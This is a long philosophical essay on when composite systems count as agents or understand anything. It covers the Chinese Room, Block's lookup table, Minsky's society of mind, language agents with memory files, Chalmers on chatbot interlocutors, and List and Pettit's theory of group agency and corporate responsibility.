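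In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Cotton-Barratt reads Drexler's recent essays as a survey of what people could build, neither a straight forecast nor quite a prescription. He takes Drexler's point to be that AI's largest effects need not depend on agents. Though he admires the work, he says it doesn't cover when people would want agents even if powerful non-agents were available. A system can also contain many agents without being an agent itself. *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), an issue of the Import AI newsletter that also discusses Drexler's ideas, predicts an internet populated by scrapers, humans and AI agents, and compares it to an ecology of predators and prey.

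Drexler himself raises what may be the weakest point in his current position. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* he argues that specialized components with explicit interfaces make AI easier to inspect, because people can watch what passes between them. But in the same essay he expects components to exchange vectors instead of text, because vectors convey more meaning more efficiently. Shah warned in 2019 that closer integration would make the messages unreadable. If Drexler is right about the vectors, the travel system will keep its four parts and its fixed protocol, but the approver will need another AI system to interpret what the planner sent to the booker.

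## A room that answers in Chinese

If the parts of the travel system exchange vectors, its approver will handle messages that she can't read. The philosopher John Searle (1980) based a famous argument on someone in this position. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, he imagines that he is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside hand him three batches of Chinese writing and an English rule book that tells him which Chinese shapes to hand back when he sees certain others. To the people outside, the batches are general knowledge about restaurants, a story, and questions about the story, and the shapes he hands back are answers. Suppose the story is about a customer who gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. If they ask whether the customer ate it, Searle hands back the Chinese for "no", although the story doesn't mention it. Eventually his answers are as good as a native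 speaker's.

The room is a system made of a man, a rule book and slips of paper. The slips carry questions, answers and intermediate results, and the man follows the book's rules by matching the shapes of symbols. The parts work by a fixed protocol that doesn't let him ask what a symbol means or suggest a different reply. Anyone else who reads English could replace him without changing the answers.

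Searle points out that he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. He accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines. His argument concerns understanding, meaning knowledge of what the symbols are about. It doesn't address whether the room is an agent, though he touches on intentions when he discusses a robot.

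### Does the whole room understand?

The most common objection is the systems reply. Its supporters agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they say the whole system does, including the rule book and the slips. Components often lack an ability that the whole has. For example, the traffic predictor can't find a route.

Searle answers that the man could memorize the rule book and do all the work in his head. He could then answer questions outdoors. The whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol means "hamburger". Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, because it is just a part of the man.

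The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports several responses. Jack Copeland notes that parts of our brains may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even if we couldn't solve them ourselves. So a part of the man might understand something that he doesn't. David Cole and Ned Block compare the man who has memorized the rules to a case of multiple personality. Cole imagines people asking him in Chinese how tall he is or what he had for breakfast. The replies come from the rule book and don't depend on the man's own height, breakfast or opinions, so if they express anyone's beliefs, those beliefs aren't his. If the book also covered Korean, the Korean replies might express different memories and deny any knowledge of Chinese.

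Searle had considered the idea of two subsystems in one head, and replied that the English subsystem knows the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He also accused his critics of begging the question, since their only evidence of understanding is that the answers are good. He is right that the rejoinders don't prove that anything in the room understands Chinese, but they show that the man's ignorance doesn't settle the matter, even after he has memorized everything.

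### Block's lookup table and the population of China

Block himself gave a strong reason not to rely on good answers alone. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagines a team of programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. They might write that side's replies as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence, B. When the person types C, it finds those that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue this way for the full hour, whatever the person types.

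Block says that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He is arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. The machine has that capacity, so if it isn't intelligent, the view is false.

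One objection is that nobody could build the machine. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences (a figure Block admits is arbitrary) and a one-hour conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, defends the behavioural view by arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This is hard to defend, since Block stipulates that every reply the machine could give within the hour is sensible.

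The lookup table is also a problem for the systems reply. If Searle's rule book were a table of this kind, the room would answer just as well, but we would have little reason to say it understood. A book with rules for working out what follows from a story would be harder to dismiss. The table therefore gives Searle's critics a reason to think the details of the program matter, which he denies.

Functionalists do care about what happens inside a system, because they identify a mental state by its causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. *Troubles with Functionalism* (Block, 1978) explains a simple version with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In state 1, a dime produces a Coke, and a nickel produces nothing but moves the machine to state 2. In state 2, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine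 to state 1. The two states can be made of anything that follows these rules. On this version of functionalism, a mind is a system with a vastly larger set of rules, and pain is one of its states.

Block then asks us to imagine an artificial body controlled by radio. Each of a billion people in China has one line of the table that describes you. Satellites display the current state as a letter. If the letter is G and a certain signal comes in, the person whose line covers that case sends the listed output and changes the letter to M. (In many retellings, each person copies a neuron instead.) For an hour, the body would behave as you would. Block doubts that there would be anything it is like to be this system, and if there isn't, having the right table isn't enough for experiences such as pain.

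*A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) discusses an objection by Paul and Patricia Churchland, who calculated that an adequate model of a mind would need at least 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ little people. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so our intuitions about a billion people may be a poor guide, though Block says his argument needs only the possibility of such a system. The case counts against functionalism about experience, but it is much weaker evidence about intelligence, because the people get from inputs to outputs the way you do, which a lookup table need not do.

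Hilary Putnam had tried to exclude such cases by ruling that nothing can feel pain if it can be divided into parts that each have the organization needed for pain. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single creature in pain. Block replies with a story about tiny people who fly spaceships that behave exactly like our elementary particles. If you moved to their region of space, you would eat and breathe this matter until your body consisted mostly of their ships, and Block thinks you would feel and think as before. So a system can have a mind even if its parts have minds too. A similar ban on agents made of agents would exclude firms and committees regardless of how they work.

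Block also has to say where his system ends. A flood in China could disrupt it by disturbing the people who run it, but he counts only signals from the artificial body as inputs. A different boundary would define a system with a different table.

### Little men who do less and less

In his discussion of robots, Searle calls himself the robot's "homunculus", or little man. Philosophers of mind distrust explanations that rely on a homunculus because they can start a regress. Suppose someone explains sight by saying that the eyes send a picture to a screen in the brain, where an inner viewer watches it. The inner viewer must also be able to see, so he needs a screen and a viewer in his own head, and so on forever. A theory that explains a person's decisions by an inner decision-maker has the same problem.

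Dennett showed how to avoid this regress in *Brainstorms* (1978). It starts only if the little man has the whole ability that he is meant to explain. A theorist can instead divide the ability among several little men whose jobs take less intelligence, then keep dividing those jobs until each is simple enough for a machine. The route planner, for example, finds the quickest path by adding minutes and comparing totals. It can add two numbers by adding digits and carrying, and a few electronic switches can add two binary digits. The switches require no understanding of roads, so there is no further little man to explain.

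Searle's man is the kind of part Dennett's method requires. He has to match shapes and follow instructions, which is much easier than answering questions about a story. If he understood Chinese, the room wouldn't explain how anything could understand Chinese. Dennett's method therefore removes one reason to expect a part to understand. But it doesn't prove that simple parts add up to understanding, and Searle could accept the decomposition as an account of how the room produces its answers.

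Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the fullest version of this idea in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He describes a mind as a large collection of simple processes, none of which has a mind. His best-known example is a child building a tower of blocks. A process called Builder switches on three others. Begin selects a place for the tower, Add puts another block on it, and End checks whether it is high enough. Add in turn uses Find, Get and Put. Suppose a red block is on the tower and a blue one is on the floor. Find uses See to locate the blue block. Get uses Move to bring the hand to it and Grasp to pick it up. Put uses Move again to carry it to the tower and Release to let it go. End then checks the height, and if the tower is still too low, Add runs again.

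Find must ignore blocks already in the tower, or Get will take them out to reuse them. Builder also doesn't explain why the child plays with blocks at all. Minsky puts Builder under a process called Play, which competes with others such as Eat and Sleep. Play may also supervise a process called Wrecker, which knocks towers down. Minsky suggests that when processes under the same supervisor stay in conflict, the supervisor grows weaker against its rivals. A long conflict between Builder and Wrecker would then make the child more likely to leave her blocks and go to eat.

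Minsky calls each small process an agent, and he calls a group of them an agency when he considers what the group does and ignores how it does it. He describes Builder as an agency that knows how to make towers, although as an agent it only switches other processes on. Few of Minsky's agents would count as agents for Pettit. Grasp, for example, closes the hand when something switches it on, but can't look for another way if that fails. The group can recover from a failure, because if a block falls off, See reports a lower tower and Add fetches another block. Minsky and Seymour Papert built a block-building robot at MIT in the late 1960s with a mechanical hand, a camera and hundreds of small programs. The robot was evidence that such a division of labour can produce towers, but not that children's minds are divided in this way.

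### From understanding to agency

Suppose the slips in Searle's room come from tea merchants, and the rule book makes the room buy tea. The room starts with a low offer, raises it slowly, and writes to another merchant if one refuses to sell. The man wants to go home at five and doesn't know that he is buying tea.

The systems reply works at least as well here. The man's lack of interest in tea is no evidence that the room lacks the goal of getting it. The room has that goal by Pettit's standard, since it gets tea in different ways as circumstances change and would do so with another man inside. The rejoinder to the memorized version also applies. If the man learned the book by heart, he would carry out a buying strategy that served none of his own wishes.

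Searle's appeal to his own experience does not extend from understanding to agency. He knows directly that he doesn't understand Chinese, and he would also know that he doesn't intend to buy tea. But neither Pettit's test nor Dennett's depends on how things seem to one component, and any merchant can observe the buying pattern.

Searle also applies the argument to robots. The man inside the robot doesn't know that some of the Chinese symbols now come from a camera and that others move its arms and legs. Searle agrees that if the robot behaved like a person, we would reasonably credit it with intentions. He thinks we would stop once we learned about the man, because we could then explain the robot's behaviour without appealing to intentions. This test seems too strict, because Dennett's Martians could explain every movement of Searle's arm by physics, and he would still have intentions. Searle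 would answer that brains have the causal powers to produce intentions and that programs alone do not. But then his argument depends on this claim about brains, and discovering the man inside adds little support for it.

Searle's argument does apply to agency if representation requires the kind of meaning he has in mind. He holds that a computer's symbols have meaning only for the people who program and use it. If he is right, the tea buyer has no representations of prices to act on, so it is not an agent in the full sense. Pettit requires less, since his kitchen robot needs only internal states that track fallen objects and guide its movements. A merchant who wants to know whether the room will pay more can rely on this weaker notion of representation, whether or not Searle is right about meaning.

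Understanding wouldn't make the original room much of an agent either. It answers questions about hamburgers when asked and doesn't try to bring anything about, so it is similar to Drexler's translator.

Block's lookup table applies more directly to agency. He argues that programmers could in principle make a table for a whole robot, because a person's senses can distinguish only so many inputs in a given time. Such a robot might buy tea, try another merchant when refused, and do everything else an agent would. Its behaviour alone could not show whether it was an agent or a recording of its programmers' decisions. Pettit's internal robustness helps to tell them apart. If a rule book calculates offers from a price limit, changing the limit changes all later offers consistently, whereas each offer in a table is a separate entry that can be changed without affecting the rest. The China case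 is much less relevant to agency, because none of the accounts by Pettit, Dennett, and Barandiaran and colleagues requires experience.

### A language model with a memory file and a plan

A language agent is a composite whose parts pass ordinary text to each other. The main example in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) is the residents of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a memory file that starts with a description of its job, relationships and goals, and the program adds sentences about what the resident observes. Every night a planning routine gives the language model the resident's goals and important memories and asks for a detailed plan for the next day, which the resident can revise if something happens. Periodically, the program asks the model to draw general conclusions from the memories and adds these to the file.

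One resident's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The resident went round the town inviting everyone and asking what activities they would like, then worked their answers into the plan. The language model did most of the processing, but it could not have organized the party alone, because it does not itself keep memories from one day to the next. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare its role in the agent to that of the cerebral cortex in a person.

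Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go through the main theories of belief and desire to argue that such an agent has both. Representationalists require states that have content, cause behaviour, and mostly obey the common-sense rules about belief and desire. A sentence in the memory file seems to qualify. It can be true or false, it affects what the agent does, and the sentence "You desire to hold a party" leads to invitations, much as the desire would in a person. Dispositionalists usually require only suitable tendencies to act and reason, and interpretationists such as Dennett require only that the intentional stance works. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that an agent that meets the representationalist's conditions will also meet these. They acknowledge an exception for theories on which beliefs or desires involve conscious feelings.

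The memory file makes their case stronger than it would be for a language model alone. If someone deleted every mention of the party from it, the resident would probably stop inviting people, but the party would probably go ahead if the language model were replaced with another of similar ability. This suggests that the goal belongs to the composite, as the tea-buying goal belongs to the room and not to the man.

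Still, the English meaning of a sentence in the file doesn't settle what the agent believes, because that depends on how the system uses the sentence. Suppose a programmer added a routine that stored the opposite of every sentence and reversed it again on retrieval. The file would contain a sentence denying that there was a party, but the resident would still invite guests. So Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need the whole arrangement to work in the right way, not just the right words in the file.

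According to OwnYourAI, a company that publishes summaries of AI research, a philosopher named Bradley argues that someone could replace the language model with a lookup table that gave the same outputs, and the agent would behave as before. Since a lookup table seems to have no beliefs or desires, he concludes that the agent's behaviour can't establish that it has any, and that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need to explain what goes on inside the model. This is a good objection to an argument from behaviour. It is less damaging to their argument from the memory file, because the file would still guide the agent. But a table covering every possible file and request would already contain all the planning, so the file would only select an answer that someone had worked out in advance. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also introduced a requirement to keep fictional and social entities from counting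 as having mental states. Bradley argues that this requirement is either false or threatens to exclude language agents as well.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, are closer to Searle. They argue that words have literal meaning only if suitable intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, it is less clear that the sentences a model adds to a memory file have the kind of content representationalists require. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the sentences get their content from what they do in the agent. The dispute then returns to whether tracking and guiding are enough for representation.

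Current models' preferences also appear to be unstable. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared models' stated preferences with their choices. The two agreed to some extent, but only for certain models and more in some conditions than in others. In a second experiment, the models' answers generally changed when the researchers varied the prompts. A language agent may be more consistent if its goal is written in a file, though the model still has to interpret the goal each time.

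Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go on to conclude that some AI systems may have wellbeing, so that things can go well or badly for them. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* (2026), replies that welfare still requires consciousness. Someone who accepts this can still count the party planner as an agent.

### Which entity is one talking to?

Someone chatting with a language model may also wonder which thing would have the beliefs and desires. David Chalmers took up this question in a 2025 paper and in a Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. In the talk's abstract, he refers to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it has the belief, whether or not the belief is real.

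Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out the candidates Chalmers considers. One is the model, an abstract function defined by its design and trained parameters. Chalmers rejects it because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different conversations. He also rejects the running hardware, because a company may process one message of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, while each machine also handles other people's conversations.

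A better candidate is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. But some services switch to a different model partway through, for example when a question needs longer reasoning, so the user would be talking to two entities in turn. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. In choosing it, he gives most weight to his requirement that the entity persist through the conversation. He also wants it to process the inputs and outputs, to be a single system with coherent beliefs and desires, and to really have the quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires it appears to have.

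Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks the persisting partner is an illusion. In his view, only the transcript and the use of the same parameters connect one step of the computation with the next, and that is too little. Beckmann and Butlin answer that a model also retrieves vectors it computed for earlier words. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the step after 100 words or word-pieces draws on 64,000 of these links to earlier steps, each carrying 128 numbers. They think these links favour the virtual instance over the thread. The links are real connections within the computation, but the same model could recalculate the vectors from the transcript, so Birch might say they add little to the connections he already counted. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the view that the entity is a persona, the character a model adopts.

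Other writers doubt the question or the way Chalmers approaches it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, criticizes him for concentrating on the mechanics and leaving out phenomenology, the study of experience. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe. This view is plausible for a chat about the weather but less convincing for a language agent that books a flight, because the traveller gets a real ticket whether or not she was pretending.

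A language agent's memory file offers a further answer, because it can outlast both the conversation and the model. The same language model can serve every resident of Smallville, including those who aren't planning a party, so the goal of holding a party can't be a fixed feature of the model. The goal belongs more naturally to the resident, which consists of the memory file, the planning routine and whichever model is processing them. In the same way, clerks in three cities could take turns running Searle's tea room, mailing the rule book and the slips to each other, and a merchant could still treat the room as one buyer.

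## A committee that decides by a voting rule

Unlike the man in Searle's room, who needs no opinion about tea for the room to buy it, the members of a committee usually have opinions on what it decides. Yet the majority's opinions on different questions can contradict each other even when no member's opinions do. This is a problem for the natural view that talk of a committee's beliefs is shorthand for what most of its members believe. Pettit and another philosopher, Christian List, have used it to argue that some groups are agents.

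Their main example, from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, is a court of three judges. By law, a defendant is liable for breach of contract if and only if there was a valid contract and his conduct breached it. All three judges accept the law but disagree about the case.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
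| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's views are consistent, but if the court follows the majority on every question, it holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that he isn't liable. This happens because A and B form the majority on the contract, A and C form the majority on the breach, and only A belongs to both majorities.

List and Pettit also give a more extreme case, in which three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so every premise passes by two votes to one. If the group follows its votes on the premises, it will adopt a plan that all its members oppose.

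### Why other voting rules fail too

Changing the size of the majority doesn't solve the problem. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved a theorem about any rule that takes each member's yes-or-no judgements on connected propositions and returns judgements for the group. The propositions must include at least *P*, *Q*, "*P* and *Q*", and the negation of "*P* and *Q*". The theorem has four conditions.

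- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' views, provided each member's views are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Complete means that she accepts either a proposition or its negation, consistent means that she never accepts both, and deductively closed means that she accepts whatever follows from her other views.
- Collective rationality: the group's views are also complete, consistent and deductively closed.
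- Anonymity: the result stays the same if the members swap views with one another, so nobody's vote has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's view on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

No rule satisfies all four. Let *P* be "there was a valid contract" and *Q* be "the defendant breached it". Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the court accepts a proposition depends only on its number of supporters. *P* has two supporters (A and B), *Q* has two (A and C), and the negation of "*P* and *Q*" has two (B and C). The court must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, deductive closure requires it to accept "*P* and *Q*", whose negation it has also accepted. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "*P* and *Q*", because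 it has rejected the negation. Deductive closure then requires it to accept *P*, which it has rejected.

The proof extends to larger groups. For any odd number of judges, it adds pairs in which one judge accepts both *P* and *Q* and the other rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so their totals stay equal. For an even number, if half the judges accept "*P* and *Q*" and half accept its negation, the rule must accept both or neither.

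The proof doesn't rely on majority voting. If the court adopted whatever only a minority accepts, it would contradict itself by holding that there was no contract (C's view), no breach (B's view), and both a contract and a breach (A's view). A rule that requires unanimity avoids contradiction but isn't complete, because it leaves the court with no view on any of the three questions.

Systematicity is the easiest condition to question, and List and Pettit call it demanding. A court has good reason to treat liability differently from the other two questions, because the law makes liability depend on them. Groups can still be consistent, but the theorem shows that a group has to give up at least one of the conditions, and the choice affects how much like an agent it will be.

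### Premises, conclusions and second thoughts

The court could vote only on the contract and the breach, and derive the verdict from those two results. It would then find the defendant liable, although two of its three judges disagree. This gives up systematicity, since the judges' opinions on liability no longer count. The procedure is a fixed protocol, and a clerk who knew nothing about contracts could work out the verdict from the first two columns of the table. The court would never contradict itself on these questions, even if no one noticed that a contradiction had been possible.

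Someone still has to decide which propositions are the premises. Legal doctrine settles this for the court, but List and Pettit point out that other groups may have no agreed answer. On a promotions committee, one member may reason from a candidate's experience to the decision, while another is sure the candidate shouldn't be promoted and infers that something must be wrong with his experience. The choice of premises can also determine what the group concludes. If the judges voted on the contract and liability, they would conclude that there was a contract but no breach. If they voted on the breach and liability instead, they would conclude that there was a breach but no contract, which makes little sense in law.

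Alternatively, each judge can reason privately and the court can count only the final verdicts. The defendant then wins by two votes to one. The court is consistent because it has only one view, but it can't explain that view. If the claimant asks why he lost, the court can't answer that there was no contract or that there was no breach, because a majority of the judges disagrees with each explanation. If he later sues over another payment under the same contract, the court will have to decide whether the contract was valid.

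Any group with a lasting purpose has this difficulty, even if it considers one question at a time. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it votes on whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide. Counting votes on each conclusion therefore seems insufficient for agency, because it doesn't make one decision consistent with the next.

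Pettit's preferred solution in *Five elements of group agency* (2023) is a straw vote. The members vote on each issue as it arises and check whether the result is consistent with their earlier votes. If it is, they adopt it for the time being; otherwise, they identify the smallest set of conflicting votes and discuss which to give up. The three judges would accept that there was a contract and that it was breached, discover the conflict when they voted on liability, and have to reverse one of the three votes. If nobody is willing to reverse a vote, the group fails and may have to dissolve. A group can also have a separate committee check for conflicts or even resolve them.

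Pettit argues that majority voting can lead a group to contradict itself, and that a group bound to follow its majorities can't respond when someone points out the contradiction. A group that revises its votes constructs a view of its own instead of taking it from the count. This raises the question of whether a group must notice and repair its inconsistencies to be an agent.

By the standard of Pettit's kitchen robot, a committee doesn't seem to need to check its own views for contradictions to count as an agent. The robot doesn't check its own states this way, and a fixed rule that kept the committee's views consistent could guide it just as reliably. But voting on premises works only if someone has correctly foreseen how the issues are connected. If a new law or discovery makes two premises incompatible, the procedure has no step to handle this. A group that has to cope with many new situations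 therefore needs some way to compare its views with one another and revise them.

A program could carry out the straw vote by a fixed rule, always dropping the conflicting vote with the narrowest majority, or the latest one if the majorities are equal. In the judges' case, it would drop the verdict and find the defendant liable. So for agency, whether the procedure can detect and remove conflicts matters more than whether the members do so by discussion. Discussion is more useful when the choice needs judgement, since the narrowest majority may have been right.

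List and Pettit consider other solutions, which suit fewer groups. One is to encourage members' views to converge. Majority voting is consistent for an odd number of members if they can line up so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The person in the middle is then in every majority, so the group adopts her views, which are consistent. The three judges can't line up this way. Another solution is to let one person decide everything, which gives up anonymity. Pettit notes that the result may be better described as one powerful individual with many helpers than as a group agent.

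A group could also give up completeness by requiring a very large majority. If there are *k* propositions, not counting negations, the group accepts only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. With three propositions, fewer than a third of the members reject any one that passes, so at least one member accepts everything that passes. Because her views are consistent, the group's are too. For the three judges, this rule requires unanimity, and the court would decide nothing. List and Pettit expect that most groups with such a rule would be unable to get anything done.

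### From the theorem to a mind of its own

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) uses this dilemma to argue that some groups are agents. Contradictory views can't guide a group that declares purposes and acts on them, so the group must make sure that its own views are consistent, and it isn't enough for each member to be consistent. When the votes fall as the judges' did, every complete and consistent set of views includes at least one that the majority rejects. The group will then sometimes act on a view that most of its members reject, or even, as with the safety guard, one that all of them reject. Pettit concludes that such groups are subjects with beliefs and intentions of their own.

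One objection is that the members' views still determine the group's views. Anyone who has the table of votes and knows the court's rule can predict the verdict without thinking about what the court believes. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, accepts this dependence, which philosophers call supervenience. He and Pettit reply that it doesn't hold proposition by proposition. Knowing what each member thinks about liability isn't enough to know what the group thinks about it.

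Comparing the safety guard case with a hypothetical second company shows this. In the second company, all three owners oppose the sacrifice because they think the danger is slight. The owners of both companies unanimously reject the sacrifice, but both companies go by their votes on the premises, so the first buys the guard and the second doesn't. No rule of the form "the company favours the plan if enough owners favour it" can be right for both.

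This is a good reply to anyone who thinks "the company believes" means "most of the owners believe". It works less well against a critic who offers a longer translation, such as "the owners agreed to go by the premises, and a majority accepted each one", which explains the purchase without giving the company any beliefs. A spreadsheet could also combine the votes and return a result that none of the owners favoured, without being an agent. The theorem is about judgements, and an agent also needs goals and a way to act on them. The positive case for group agency therefore has to come from how a group behaves over time.

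Pettit makes the same distinction with a case of people on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but he doesn't count them as a group agent, because nothing about how they are organized determines what they would have done if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff instead. A corporation or a church has procedures for making new plans when circumstances change, and those procedures remain when its members are replaced. By this standard, a court that sits for years and follows its own precedents is a much better candidate for a group agent than three judges who meet for a single case.

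*Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend, 2013) raises a puzzle about how a group could become an agent. On Pettit's account, people become a group agent by undertaking to reason collectively, but it seems that only an existing agent could do that. The beach case suggests an answer, because if strangers can form a chain without being a group agent, founders can presumably adopt a voting procedure without being one. The group agent would then come into existence as they keep using the procedure.

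### Are group agents fictions?

List argues in two steps that group agents are more than useful fictions like the one we use when we say that a country is angry. First, social scientists can't make sense of how some organized groups behave without treating them as agents with goals and beliefs. Second, if we need to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think that it has the property. Physicists accept electromagnetic fields for the same reason. List's examples include firms in economics and the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, whose dealings theorists often model as a game between two rational players. He excludes random crowds and even workers on strike, because their members' individual goals can explain what they do.

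The first step is the more doubtful one. We can explain the judges' verdict by their votes and the voting rule. Nobody could collect all the relevant facts about a large company's staff, but this might only show that observers have limited time. Dennett's stockbroker example gives List a better answer. The company would have entered the same market with many different sets of employees, even if they had held different opinions and taken different paths through its procedures. A record of what each employee actually did leaves out this pattern. The answer is convincing only where the pattern exists, so it supports treating some companies as agents more than others.

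List's view is also stronger than Dennett's. List treats successful prediction only as evidence that a company is an agent, and thinks it is one because it has goals, representations and the capacity to act on them. The Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela took a position in between, holding that a group's beliefs and intentions are partly fictitious, because only creatures with brains literally have them, but that the group still has real effects through members who act in its name.

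Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an evolutionary account of how individuals synchronize their intentions, based on the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello. If an account of that kind could explain everything that firms and states do, List would lose the first step of this argument for the reality of group agents. But an account of how cooperation began might explain how people became able to run a company without explaining why the company bought a safety guard that none of them wanted.

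### Promises, excuses and blame

Pettit calls an agent conversable if others can reason with it, challenge what it does, and expect it to keep its word. He thinks many groups are conversable, unlike the kitchen robot. A conversable group avows beliefs, makes promises through a spokesperson, and answers for its failures. Pettit also argues that behaviour without conversation would never be enough evidence that a group is an agent.

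He explains this by comparing three ways of telling someone about one's attitudes. Suppose Anna says she intends to help a friend move house on Saturday and then doesn't turn up. If she was only reporting her intention, she has two excuses: she was mistaken about what she intended, or she changed her mind. If she avowed the intention, she gave up the first excuse, and if she pledged it, she gave up both. Her words become more credible as she gives up excuses, because she has more to lose if she doesn't follow through.

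A group's spokesperson gives the group an intention by announcing it, rather than reporting on a mind that already exists, because the members have agreed to follow what she says in the group's name. If she announces that the company intends to replace a faulty part, the company can't later say that she misread its mind. The company can also pledge the intention if it gains enough from being trusted, and it then gives up the excuse of having changed its mind. Pettit takes the idea of the spokesperson from Thomas Hobbes, who thought that a group could also speak by majority vote, but the judges' case shows why that doesn't always work.

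Members needn't take part willingly. Pettit requires only that they know they are helping the group do what it does, so a worker who takes a job to avoid starving can still be part of a group agent. But enough people have to act on what the spokesperson says. If a company's press office promises to replace faulty parts and the repair department never hears of it, the company has made little commitment to replacing them.

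Pettit ties responsibility to conversability because blaming someone means giving them reasons. We can train a dog or fence it in, but we can't persuade it that it wronged us. Building on Pettit's work, List says that to be held responsible, an agent must be able to judge right and wrong and act on those judgements, have access to the information it needs, and control its choice. He thinks well-organized companies can meet these conditions, for instance through ethics committees and compliance departments whose findings change what the company does.

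Pettit's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company was sloppy at every level, yet the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, in which an agent causes harm for which we would fully blame a human being, but the people involved are together less than fully responsible. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that recognizing the company itself as responsible can close such gaps, and that its responsibility doesn't reduce to that of its members. Individuals are still responsible for their own parts, whether they carried out a decision, authorized it or designed the organization.

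A gap alone doesn't prove that the group is responsible. List points out that when a hurricane does enormous damage and nobody is to blame, we don't conclude that the hurricane is. To be responsible, the company must satisfy the three conditions independently.

A critic could also say that a company is conversable only because the people in it are. The complaints officer understands the complaint, and the company has no further understanding of its own. List answers that it doesn't matter how an organization responds to reasons, as long as it responds as an organization. This seems right for deciding whom to sue or ask for an apology. A company can fail to be conversable even though its employees are, for example if they all agree that a practice is wrong but the company's procedures never let that opinion affect a decision.

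### Must a group keep itself going?

Barandiaran and colleagues would ask instead whether the group's own processes sustain one another. A bakery comes close to this because its sales pay for flour and wages, its workers use the flour to make bread, and the bread brings in more sales. If any of these processes stops for long, the others stop too.

The three-judge court does much worse at sustaining itself. The state pays its judges and appoints their successors, the legislature writes its rules, and other people bring it cases. It could issue terrible verdicts for years without running out of money. Yet it can have consistent views, give reasons for them and correct its mistakes. The bakery could ignore every complaint and still sustain itself as long as people bought the bread. The two standards therefore don't pick out the same groups.

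Tomczyk thinks groups can be agents by the biological account because their living members supply the self-maintaining activity. She also discusses a distinction by Ezequiel Di Paolo, one of Barandiaran's co-authors, between a system that merely produces itself and one that also adapts when its situation gets worse. Di Paolo counts only the second as an agent. Pettit's straw vote is somewhat like this adaptation, since it helps a group repair contradictions that might otherwise break it up.

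The biological account is better at identifying a group's boundary than conversability, which doesn't tell us much about who belongs. It gives a reason to include the baker and exclude her customers, although the business needs both. The account is less useful for assigning blame, because there is little reason to make a group's responsibility depend on where its money comes from. A ferry company that depended on a government subsidy would owe passengers the same care as one that paid its own way, and could answer to them just as well.

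### List's comparison with AI

List describes group agents as AI systems whose hardware is social instead of electronic. He thinks brains, computers and organizations can all support agency if they have the right states and capacities. AI can also create responsibility gaps. For example, a self-driving car may cause a harm for which we would have blamed a human driver, even if everyone who designed, approved and operated the car was careful.

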